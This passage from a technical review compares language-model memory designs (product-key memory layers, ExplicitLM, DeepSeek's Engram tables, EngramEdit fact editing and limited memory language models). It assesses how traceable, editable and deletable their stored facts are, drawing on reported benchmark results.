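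This makes the slots easier to explore than those of Berges and colleagues. A researcher already knows that the 12 slots in the row for "bank" relate to that word, and only has to find out when the model uses each one. In published examples for "bank", "bug" and "drive", the model used the same slot for sentences that shared a sense of the word and a different slot for a sentence with another sense.

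Those examples come from a single place in one model. For a broader test, Li and colleagues used 670 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset that records whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences. They compared the selected slots at 144 places in the network (each a combination of layer and attention head). At 110 of them, the slots overlapped more when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. When they compared the full sets of weights instead, the same-meaning pairs were more similar at 117 places.

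If the selection were unrelated to meaning, one would expect about 72. But the places aren't independent, because they belong to one network and were tested on the same sentences. The counts also show only the direction of the difference, not its size. Two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense also tend to share a topic and often a grammatical pattern, so the selection may depend on either of those instead. Li and colleagues call the evidence descriptive and say that experiments that intervene on the slots would be needed to establish whether the behaviour matters for accuracy.

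The test also covers only when the model selects a slot, not what the slot's vector adds. We could know that a slot handles the financial sense of "bank" without knowing which facts about banks it contains.

### Slots with a known source

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, come closest to reading individual slots. They changed the product-key design so that the model writes to its slots while it reads a text, not only during training. Each position in the text updates the slots it selects. The researchers recorded which position last wrote to each slot, so they can label a slot with the words its contents came from.

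They demonstrated this on a small model with 262,144 slots in each of its memory layers. They hid a few codes in a passage of about 4,000 tokens, had the model read the passage four times, and asked for the code belonging to ID 8320, which was 964876. For each digit of the answer, they listed the eight slots that each of two memory layers used. Most came from the right place in the passage. Others came from one of the other hidden numbers, or from unrelated words such as "a bottle of water". The model still gave the right answer because the correct slots outweighed the rest.

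An auditor would find this very useful, but it is only one worked example. The label gives a slot's latest source, not its full contents. Each update adjusts the existing vector, so traces of earlier text may remain, and several positions can write to the same slot in one step.

A record of sources is much harder to keep for knowledge from pretraining. The original product-key design also updates only the selected slots for each input, so in principle developers could log every training text that changed a slot. But if each token selects 128 of a million slots, as in Lin and colleagues' model, a trillion training tokens would contribute to the average slot about 120 million times, which is too many to summarize as the source of one fact.

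### ExplicitLM: slots that contain text

A more direct solution is to put text in the slots. In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a memory of a million entries that all the network's layers share. Each entry is a sequence of up to 16 tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands 324 meters tall."

To read the memory, the model uses product keys to narrow the million entries to 16 candidates, then selects the one whose key is most similar to the query. It converts that entry's tokens back into vectors and uses them in its computation. Because the choice of a single entry is all-or-nothing, it normally gives training no information about how to choose better. Yu and colleagues work around this with a standard technique, Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator. The model predicts using only the chosen entry, but training adjusts the query as if the model had used a weighted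 mix of all the candidates.

By default, 20% of the entries are Wikipedia facts that the developers select and keep fixed during training. Each has an identifier that links it to its source. The model learns the other 80%. Those entries also consist of tokens, so a person can always print them, but a sequence of 16 real words can still be meaningless, and Yu and colleagues don't report whether the learned entries make sense. Only the 200,000 fixed entries are therefore known to be *readable* in the sense used here. The store is also small. Even if all million entries were full, they would hold 16 million tokens, compared with RETRO's 1.75 trillion.

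Yu and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary transformer on three tasks. The first asks for the missing object of a fact, the second for the relation between two things, and the third whether a statement is true. In each cell, the ordinary model's accuracy comes first:

| Training examples | Missing object | Relation | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9% / 28.4% | 38.3% / 70.0% | 61.7% / 66.0% |
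| 50,000 | 30.2% / 73.9% | 83.8% / 90.4% | 83.3% / 86.3% |
| 100,000 | 56.8% / 80.9% | 91.9% / 92.7% | 88.9% / 89.8% |

The headline improvement of "43.67%" is the difference in percentage points for missing objects at 50,000 examples. All the test questions were about facts in the fixed entries, and the researchers had removed those facts from the training data, so ExplicitLM could look up facts that the ordinary model had never seen. The result shows that ExplicitLM can use its memory, but not that its design beats an ordinary transformer trained on the same facts.

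Good results on naming the relation are weak evidence that a model has looked anything up. With 100,000 examples, the ordinary model named the right relation 91.9% of the time without having seen the facts. Given a person and a city, for instance, "was born in" is a reasonable guess.

The retrieval records support the same conclusion. On the relation task, at least one layer had retrieved a relevant entry for 65% to 71% of the correct answers, depending on the amount of training data, compared with 21% to 37% of the wrong answers. This is a correlation, though Yu and colleagues take it as confirmation that retrieval contributes directly to performance. The model also gave about a third of its correct answers without retrieving anything relevant.

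In one experiment, they did intervene on the memory, replacing the entry the model had selected in each of two layers with the most relevant one available. Accuracy on missing objects rose from 70.9% to 74.5% with 50,000 training examples, and from 79.1% to 81.0% with 100,000. So the entries have some causal effect, but even with the right entry in both layers, the model got about one in five answers wrong. A more informative experiment would replace a true entry with a false one, as in the tests of Atlas.

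### Correcting and deleting what the slots hold

Both designs are *traceable*, but ExplicitLM's trace is a short list of sentences, while the trace for a memory layer like that of Lin and colleagues is a list of 128 numbers per token. With such a layer, a ten-word answer would involve well over a thousand slot readings.

The slots of a memory layer also causally affect the model's answers. Lin and colleagues changed only slot values, and the model learned to answer new questions. But this is evidence about hundreds of slots together. Changing any single slot may have too small an effect to notice, because many others contribute to the same fact.

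A memory layer is probably not *complete*. In Lin and colleagues' model, 21 of the 22 blocks still have an ordinary feed-forward layer, which can store the same facts, just as RETRO's weights can. Even a store-off test would be hard to interpret. Switching off kNN-LM's datastore leaves a working language model, but a memory layer replaces a part that the network needs. If the model fails a question with the layer switched off, it may have lost the fact or some more general ability that it needs to answer any question. A fair test would compare the damage on factual questions with the damage on text that requires no particular knowledge.

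ExplicitLM has a better claim to completeness for its fixed entries, because the researchers kept those facts out of the training data. They did this to make the test fair, and did not delete entries to check which facts the model could still recall. The model gave some correct answers without a relevant entry, so a wrong or missing entry won't reliably stop it from answering.

*Editing* a memory layer takes training, though less disruptive training than usual. Lin and colleagues tested whether a model can learn additional facts, which is easier than changing an answer it already gives, such as from "Paris" to "Lyon". They did not test deletion. Setting a fact's core slots to zero would be a crude way to delete it and would probably damage whatever else those slots store.

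Recent edits are easier to undo. An operator can save the old values of the 500 slots before changing them, and restoring those values later returns the model exactly to its earlier state, as long as no other edit has changed the same slots since. If an operator makes 1,000 edits in a row and each one picks 500 of the million slots at random, later edits will change about 200 of the slots from the first one. The overlap would be greater for related facts, which tend to use the same slots.

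In ExplicitLM, correcting a fact should only require overwriting up to 16 tokens. The entry's key is a separate learned vector, so the model would still find the corrected entry when someone asks the same question. Adding a new fact is harder, because it needs a key that matches questions about it, and the product-key grid doesn't let anyone set one key independently of the others. Yu and colleagues present easy updating as a main advantage, but they don't test it by changing a stored fact and then asking the model about it.

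## Engram: lookup tables indexed by short word sequences

A memory layer finds its slots by comparing learned vectors, so finding out which slots a sentence uses requires running the model. Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek, finds its entries from the text alone. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, based it on n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Engram also looks up short word sequences, but it retrieves learned vectors instead of counts and gives them to a transformer as extra input.

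Engram is based on the idea that much of any text consists of names and set phrases, whose meaning hardly depends on context. An ordinary transformer has to work out that meaning again every time. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who had a language model describe what its layers had computed at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". For the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. For the fourth, it described a title for female sovereigns, and only for the sixth did it describe Diana herself. A lookup could in principle supply much of this information in one step.

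### From "Princess of Wales" to a vector

Suppose that each word is one token and the network has reached "Wales". In Engram-27B, the main model in the paper, the module works like this:

1. Merge equivalent tokens. A fixed list maps "Wales", "wales" and " Wales" with a leading space to the same number.
2. Take the last two tokens ("of wales") and the last three ("princess of wales").
3. Turn each sequence into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed formulas that scramble any input into a number within a given range. There are eight for each length, each with its own table, so the module reads 16 rows.
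4. Join the 16 rows end to end into one long vector e.
5. Multiply e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v. Compare the key with h, the vector that the network has computed so far at "Wales", to get the gate:

α = σ( norm(h)·norm(k) / √d )

6. Multiply the value by the gate and add the result to the network's vector at "Wales".

Here d is the number of coordinates in h, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The normalisation rescales both vectors to length √d, so the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between them, leaving aside learned scaling factors. With d = 2,560, as in Engram-27B, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A slight change in context can therefore switch an entry almost fully on or off, though a gate never reaches exactly zero.

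The gate lets the network scale down a retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context. This is necessary because a word sequence retrieves the same rows wherever it appears. For example, "of Wales" retrieves the same rows in a sentence about a princess as in one about a university.

In step 6, between the multiplication and the addition, Engram-27B also passes the gated values through a small convolution, which mixes in the values from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier. The backbone keeps four parallel versions of its vector at each position, each with its own gate. Engram modules are at layers 2 and 15 of 30, so every token has eight gates.

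Cheng and colleagues published pictures of these gates for a few sentences. The values are high at the end of "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way", a phrase with no factual content. Some of the gates showed no interpretable pattern, and the researchers displayed the ones that matched phrases best.

### What three words can and cannot pick out

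At "Wales", the module's lookup uses only three tokens, so it retrieves the same rows whether the sentence is about Diana or Catherine. The backbone has to distinguish the two women through attention to the first name. In the experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a lookup of this length could replace the steps up to the royal title but not the last step, which identifies Diana.

The France example shows how a fact might fit into such a table. In "The capital of France is", the last three tokens at "France" are "capital of France", which contain both the subject and the relation. Training could make the rows for that sequence push the network directly towards "Paris". In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", no sequence of three tokens contains both the name and the relation. At "in", the module looks up "was born in", which is the same whoever the subject is. The fact that she was born in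 Sweden would have to be in the rows for "Astrid Lindgren", along with everything else about her, and the backbone would have to pick it out later. Causal tracing of ordinary transformers similarly locates information about the subject at the last token of its name.

### Unrelated phrases in the same row

No table could have a separate row for every possible phrase. Merging reduces DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%, to roughly 99,000. These can form almost 10 billion pairs and about 10¹⁵ triples. In a table of 16 million rows, about 600 possible pairs or 60 million triples would share each row, though the great majority never occur in real text.

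This is why each sequence has eight hash functions. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share rows in the other seven as well, so each phrase still has its own combination of rows. But each row is a compromise between all the phrases that map to it, so changing one to correct "Princess of Wales" would also affect unrelated phrases.

Because Engram's hash functions are fixed, anyone with a copy of the training text could list which short phrases use each row and how often. Making the same list for a memory layer's slots would require running the model over the whole text. The list would show when the model uses a row, but nobody can read the vector stored there.

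DeepSeek chose fixed formulas for speed. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows before the network uses them. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory instead of the graphics processor's much scarcer memory, and the model ran at most 2.8% slower.

### Engram in DeepSeek and Qwen models

Unlike the other designs covered so far, Engram is already part of large released models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters and 196 billion Engram parameters, so about a quarter of the total is in the tables. The model looks up the last two, three and four tokens in two modules, at the second and fifteenth of its 40 layers. Each module has 24 tables with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. The model omits the convolution because the gain did not justify the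 added complexity. Omitting it also makes the model easier to trace, since each position receives only the rows looked up for it.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses n-gram tables. They hold 51 billion parameters, in addition to the 125 billion in the main network, and feed a single layer through the same kind of gate as Engram's (Qwen Team, 2026, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*).

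### Do the tables hold facts?

If the tables mainly stored facts, a model with Engram should improve most on factual questions. Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same number of active parameters, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. MoE-27B is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. To make Engram-27B the same size, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that each layer can choose from and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for tables. Engram-40B has 18.5 billion parameters in its tables.

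| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, facts about people and things, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| CCPM, classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

Engram-27B improved more on reasoning than on factual recall, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a store of facts. It gained 5.0 points on reasoning, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. The largest gain in the table is on classical poetry, which is full of fixed expressions. Another large gain was on finding items planted in a text of 32,000 tokens, which needs no stored knowledge. After further training on long texts, the share of items the model found rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

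Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the lookup doing work that the early layers would otherwise do to assemble common phrases, which leaves more of the network for other work. Under this explanation, the tables could hold the meanings of phrases and few facts in the usual sense.

The factual scores do not rule out that Engram's tables store facts, either. The experts they replaced could also store facts, so a small difference in scores may only mean that tables and experts store them about equally well. A model with the memory layers of Berges and colleagues scored far higher on TriviaQA than a mixture-of-experts model with more parameters. Learned keys may work better for facts than fixed phrases do, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

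The Qwen Team's results give less support to the idea that tables use parameters better than experts do. In DeepSeek's tests, the best division gave the tables 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. The Qwen Team also found the lowest loss with a 25% share, but saw no clear improvement on benchmarks over experts alone. With tables, for example, MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and a multilingual version of it from 58.3 to 56.2. The Qwen Team trained for 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 for Engram-27B, and an early advantage may fade with more training.

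When the Qwen Team added the tables to a model without removing anything, most scores rose, and again the gains were not limited to knowledge tests. With tables 50 times the size of the basic vocabulary, scores rose by 1.9 points on MMLU, 0.5 on SuperGPQA (a test of graduate-level knowledge), and 4.8 on each of two sets of mathematics problems.

If the tables helped mainly by relieving the early layers, as in DeepSeek's explanation, a lookup late in the network should help much less. Cheng and colleagues did find that layer 2 worked best and later layers did worse. In the Qwen Team's tests, however, a lookup at layer 25 lowered the loss as much as one at layer 2 (both from 1.585 to 1.541), and its average benchmark score was only half a point lower. At least in that model, the tables must be supplying something that is still useful late in the computation.

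### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues also tested the trained Engram-27B with the output of its tables set to zero and everything else unchanged. The results give a very different impression from the benchmark scores. On factual tests, the model kept only 29% (on TriviaQA) to 44% of its original score. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, it kept 81% to 93%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the "primary repository for parametric knowledge".

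Unlike a memory layer, Engram does not replace a feed-forward layer, so switching it off leaves the rest of the network intact. The high reading scores confirm that the network can still process text without Engram.

The backbone never trained without the tables, so switching them off gives it a kind of input it has not seen before. The researchers warn that this may distort results on tasks that mix several abilities, so they focus on the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading.

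The distortion seems to affect the factual scores as well. Without its tables, Engram-27B keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, which is about 15. It still has over 20 billion parameters, but it does less than half as well as a plain model that Cheng and colleagues trained with 4.1 billion parameters, no experts and no tables, which scored 33.0. Training the model without tables from the start lowers the score by 1.9 points, while removing them after training lowers it by about 36.

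There are at least two possible explanations for such a large drop. The researchers' interpretation is that the facts may be stored in the tables, leaving the experts free for other things. Alternatively, the facts may be stored in the experts, which need a cue from the tables to retrieve them. If later layers rely on the table to recognise "Princess of Wales" as one name, they may fail to retrieve anything about her without it, even though their weights still hold the facts.

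The reading tests can't separate these explanations. A model can often answer a question about a passage by matching words, without recognising who the people in it are. Reading tests are also often multiple-choice, so a damaged model can keep part of its score by guessing. On RACE-High, a reading test with four options per question, guessing would keep 32% of Engram-27B's score, while on TriviaQA it would keep almost nothing. Guessing can't explain the whole gap between 29% and 81%, but it makes the gap look larger than it is.

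A less disruptive version of the test would replace each row with the average row, so that later layers still receive roughly the kind of input they received in training. A more direct version would replace the rows for "Princess of Wales" with those for another title and check whether the model then outputs facts about the other person. Neither would be difficult with the released DeepSeek model, because the hash functions show exactly which rows to change.

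### A model that stopped using its tables

In one case, removing the tables made almost no difference. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that Vollmer built alone and trained on about 800 billion tokens before fine-tuning. The larger model, Logos, had an n-gram memory with 1.77 billion parameters feeding layers 2 and 5. During training, the gates closed in both models. When Vollmer deleted the memory from Logos, its loss on new text changed by less than 0.001, so the average probability of the correct token changed by less than 0.1%. He released both models without the memory.

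An average over ordinary text could hide the loss of a few rare facts, but a change this small makes a useful store of them unlikely. It is much less clear why the gates closed. Vollmer discovered that the optimiser he had configured never ran and that a different one had trained the attention layers throughout. He says that every conclusion about the architecture depends on this. The models are also unusual in that they pass each token through the whole network twice, and most of their layers use a recurrent method called Mamba-2 instead of attention.

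Metis-1.6 is therefore weak evidence against n-gram memory in general, but it is still a useful warning to auditors that a model can look up rows in a table with billions of parameters at every token without using them. A list of those rows would look the same as one from a model that depends on them.

### EngramEdit: changing a fact through its phrases

If facts depend on the tables, changing only table entries should be enough to change a fact. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EngramEdit*, using LongCat-Flash-Lite rather than a DeepSeek model. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Before the first layer, it looks up the last two, three and four tokens and averages the results with the ordinary vector for the current token. Unlike Engram, it has no gate.

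One of their test cases changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model itself for four other ways to phrase "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with different words just before the name.
2. Find a target. Add the same trial vector to the memory's output at the last token of the name in every phrasing, and adjust it until the model predicts "English". A penalty keeps the vector small and limits changes to how the model completes "Danielle Darrieux is a". All the weights stay fixed.
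3. List which n-grams each phrasing uses at that token. The list forms a table A, with one row per phrasing and one column per n-gram, and a 1 wherever a phrasing uses an n-gram.
4. Calculate a change for every n-gram, so that the changes in each phrasing add up to roughly the target.

For the last step, let U be the list of changes and B the list of targets. The method minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

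where uⱼ is the change to n-gram j. The first term measures how far the phrasings are from their targets. The second makes changes costly, and the cost λⱼ is higher for short or common n-grams because unrelated sentences are more likely to use them. The exact solution is U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB, where Λ is a table with the costs on its diagonal. Cai and colleagues solve it for 100 edits at once, so an n-gram that several edits share gets one change that takes all of them into account.

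A simplified case shows what the calculation does. Suppose that the memory uses only pairs and triples, that each name is a single token, and that the target is a change of 1. "Danielle Darrieux" is a pair that every phrasing shares, while triples such as "of Danielle Darrieux" and "by Danielle Darrieux" each belong to one phrasing. With the costs that Cai and colleagues use for rare n-grams (0.41 for a pair and 0.11 for a triple), the solution depends on the number of phrasings:

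| Phrasings used in the edit | Change to the shared pair | Change to each triple | Total in a phrasing used for the edit | Total in a new phrasing that shares only the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

If an edit uses a single phrasing, about four fifths of the change goes into the one triple, and the edit will probably fail when someone words the question differently. Each additional phrasing moves more of the change to the name itself.

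Cai and colleagues store edits in a list separate from the hashed tables, where changes would also affect unrelated phrases. Each edited n-gram in the list has its own vector, which is added whenever that exact sequence appears. A person can read which phrases have edits, though not what the vectors mean, and can undo an edit by deleting its entries, unless another edit has also changed them.

### How well the edits worked

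The main tests made 2,000 edits in a row. The CounterFact dataset replaces true facts with false ones, as in the Darrieux example, while the ZsRE dataset supplies answers to questions. Efficacy measures success on the original wording, generalisation measures it on wordings not used in the edit, and specificity measures performance on unrelated questions.

| Method | CounterFact: efficacy / generalisation / specificity | ZsRE: efficacy / generalisation / specificity |
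|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |
| Fine-tuning the n-gram vectors for one phrasing | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 36.9 |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |

On CounterFact, EngramEdit changed nearly every fact and lowered specificity by only 1.6 points. But the standard for success is fairly low. An edit from "French" to "English" counts if the model gives "English" a higher score than "French", even if it would write something else.

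The weaker ZsRE specificity needs careful reading because the score measures how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly, not whether its answers stayed the same. All five methods that changed the experts' weights raised the score, which preserving old answers could not do. Perhaps training on questions and answers taught those models something general about answering questions, which a change to a few phrases could not do. Cai and colleagues report that EngramEdit kept most of the answers that had been right before, but its score still fell by 3.3 points, and the scores of both methods that fine-tuned n-gram vectors directly fell further. Over 92% of the unrelated questions that the model newly got wrong used at least one edited n-gram, so an auditor could usually find the edits that might be responsible.

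The edits also left general abilities mostly intact. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six other tasks. The largest decline was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which makes sense if only one of them contains an edited phrase.

To test whether the new answers came from the edited entries, Cai and colleagues switched off the entries for one fact at a time. The new answer then disappeared almost as completely as when they switched off every edit. Switching off the same number of unrelated entries had no effect. This is good evidence that the edited entries cause the new answers, but it doesn't show much about where the original fact was stored. The old answer comes back when the edit is off, and it could come from the tables, the experts or both.

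### An entry belongs to a phrase, not to a fact

The third row of the results table shows why EngramEdit needs several phrasings. Fine-tuning the entries for a single phrasing worked 99.0% of the time on that phrasing, but only 59.1% on others. The store has entries for "Danielle Darrieux", "of Danielle Darrieux" and so on, and each of them also contributes to every other statement about her. If it had an entry for her mother tongue, changing that entry once would have been enough.

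Real tokenisers usually split rare names into several pieces, so the longest n-gram may lie entirely within the name and be the same in any sentence. That may explain how well a single phrasing did. About 2% of the new wordings used no edited entry for the fact, and they accounted for half of EngramEdit's failures to generalise.

A question can also avoid the name, for example by asking for the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*, a 1953 film with Darrieux in the lead. Nothing in that question matches an edited phrase, so at first the model processes it exactly as it would have before the edit. If it writes "Danielle Darrieux" while working out the answer, the edited entries take effect from that point.

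Results on multi-step questions fit this account. In one case, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, and the model must say who leads the country of which Santos is a citizen. EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer at once, but was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival method when the model could reason in writing first. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps contain the phrases that activate the edits. Someone who tests an edit only with direct answers could therefore get a very different result from a user who lets the model reason.

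All of these experiments used a model without gates. In Engram, the same rows produce both the value and the gate's key, so a change to the rows could also close the gate, which would cancel the change. Cai and colleagues work out how to adapt the calculation but do not test it on a gated model. It is not known how well such edits would work in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### What an auditor gets from Engram

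An auditor can work out which of Engram's rows any phrase uses and, given the training text, which phrases use a particular row. The contents of the rows are not readable.

Engram's lookups are in theory more *traceable* than those of any other store of learned vectors, but tracing them reveals little. Engram-27B reads 32 rows per token and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 48, compared with 128 in the memory layer that Lin and colleagues studied, and an auditor can list either model's rows without running it. The list depends only on the last few tokens, so "Princess of Wales" produces the same list whether the question is about her birthday or her children. It only shows which phrases are in the text, which the auditor can already see. The gates add some information about what the network took from each lookup, but recording them requires running the model.

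The tables as a whole clearly have a causal effect in Engram-27B and almost none in Metis-1.6, so each model needs a separate check. The evidence for single entries comes from edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, not from the entries that training produced.

The tables do not hold all of the model's factual knowledge. With them turned off, Engram-27B kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, which is too high to come from guessing on open questions. The backbone's share of the facts could be well above 29% if part of the drop comes from the network no longer recognising some names.

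*Editing* is possible, but much like editing ordinary weights, it takes an optimisation procedure, a set of phrasings and a check on unrelated questions. Deleting is easier in one respect, because the lookup depends only on the text. An operator could add a rule that returns zeros for one exact phrase without changing any shared rows. The rule would be easy to read and reverse, but it would remove only what the tables contribute at that phrase. The same information might still be available through a nickname, a description or the backbone.

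## Limited memory language models: facts withheld from the weights during training

In most of the designs so far, the backbone can also learn the facts in the store. SILO prevented this by keeping whole books and articles out of training, but its backbone then couldn't learn about language from those texts either. Zhao and colleagues introduced limited memory language models (LMLMs), which are trained on the full text with only individual facts withheld, such as the date in a sentence about someone's birth.

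An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), illustrates which facts to withhold with a sentence that gives Napoleon's birth date, birthplace and mother. The weights should learn that people have these attributes, because this helps with sentences about anyone. The specific date, place and name help with very few other sentences, so they go into a database.

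### One birth date, from annotation to output

Before training, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to do the same for the whole corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." becomes

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

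The brackets, comma and arrow stand for special markers in the text. The part in brackets imitates a database lookup, with the query before the arrow and the returned value after it. The same entity, relation and value also go into the database.

GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its queries relied on information that comes only later in the text. A model that writes from left to right could not produce those queries. Zhao and colleagues used another model to measure how predictable each query was from the text before it, and discarded the least predictable 10%.

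Training works as usual, except that some tokens do not count:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for returned values and the marker that closes a lookup, and 1 for everything else. In the example, this gives:

| Part of the text | Counts in training? | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
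| Opening marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes | When to look something up, and how to word the query |
| The date inside the lookup | No | Nothing |
| Closing marker | No | Nothing (the software inserts it) |
| The date in the sentence itself | Yes | To copy the value just returned |

In the last row, the model still trains on the date, but the date already appears a few tokens earlier. Suppose the model would give the date a probability of 0.001 from memory and 0.95 by copying. The loss is −log(0.001) = 6.9 in the first case and −log(0.95) = 0.05 in the second. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and once the model can copy, memorising the date would barely reduce it further. Early in training, before the model has learned to copy, the date in the sentence could still leave some trace in the weights.

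When someone asks the trained model for Napoleon's date of birth, it writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup and writes the query. The software searches the database and inserts the date, which the model then repeats to continue its sentence.

### Searching 54.6 million facts

The database has 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities. It has 8.5 million different relation names, so each name occurs about six times on average. Many of these names must be different wordings of the same relation, so an exact search would often fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore convert the query into a vector and return the entry with the most similar vector, so that "Napoleon, Birthday" finds "Napoleon, Birth Date". If no entry has a similarity of at least 0.6, the search returns "unknown".

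This flexibility also lets the model write an answer that didn't come from the database, even directly after a lookup. In one published biography, of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". It then looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player, got "Japan national team" and wrote "Shinji Ono". A reader of the finished text would have no reason to doubt either answer, but anyone who compares the text with the returned values can see at once that they don't match.

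Restricting the model to queries that exist in the database would rule out some of these mismatches. Zhao and colleagues tried this, but the accuracy of the biographies fell from 31.9% to 23.5%.

### What the first design achieved

The biography test, FActScore, splits a generated text into single claims and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. T-REx asks for the last word or phrase of a factual statement, and PopQA here means 1,399 questions about obscure people and things. Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the same text for comparison:

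| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

FActScore measures precision, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. But the LMLM made slightly more claims than the ordinary model, 33.7 per biography compared with 32.4, according to the earlier version of the paper. The researchers did help the LMLM, however, by forcing a lookup at the missing word on T-REx and raising the probability of the lookup markers for the biographies.

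They also tested how many facts to move out of the weights. They ranked the facts by how much looking each one up helped to predict the text that followed. The name of an astronomer's thesis supervisor ranked high, while the statement that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture ranked near the bottom, probably because the district's name contains the answer. A smaller model's FActScore rose from 17.2 with the top 25% of facts in the database to 26.1 with the top 50% and 30.6 with all of them, so moving even the easier facts helped.

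The limited memory model averaged 37.8% on five tests of general language ability, against 37.7% for the ordinary model, so this ability seemed unaffected. But guessing would average 30.7%, so neither model had much ability to lose.

The method requires a lot of extra computation at this scale. Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary model. Training the LMLM took another 1.7 times as much, because the lookups make the text longer, and generation was 2.2 times slower. The corpus only has to be annotated once, and several models can share the result.

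### Forgetting ten invented authors

If a fact is only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. TOFU has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, no model can have learned about them beforehand.

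In the version used here, a model first learns about all 200 invented authors and must then forget ten of them. A statistical test checks whether it responds differently to questions about those ten than a second model that never saw them. A p-value below 0.05 means the test detected a difference, so the forgetting failed. A separate score, utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

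| Model | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on all 200 authors | 0.60 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Ordinary, never trained on the ten | 0.60 | 1 |
| Ordinary, after unlearning with NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM built from Llama 3.2 1B, entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM with 382 million parameters, entries deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

NPO, a leading method that retrains the weights, passed the test but reduced the model's utility by a quarter. The LMLMs passed after only a database operation, and Zhao and colleagues report no loss of utility compared with the same models before deletion. The low figure in the last row is probably due to a weaker model rather than damage from forgetting.

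TOFU is an easy case for this method, though. Everything about the ten authors comes from a small set of questions that GPT-4o had annotated, and the researchers assumed that the database covered all of it. Facts about a real person may appear in thousands of documents, some of which the annotator will have missed. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The probability-based scores use annotated text for the LMLM and plain text for the other models, so Zhao and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

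### Co-LMLM: a lookup without a written query

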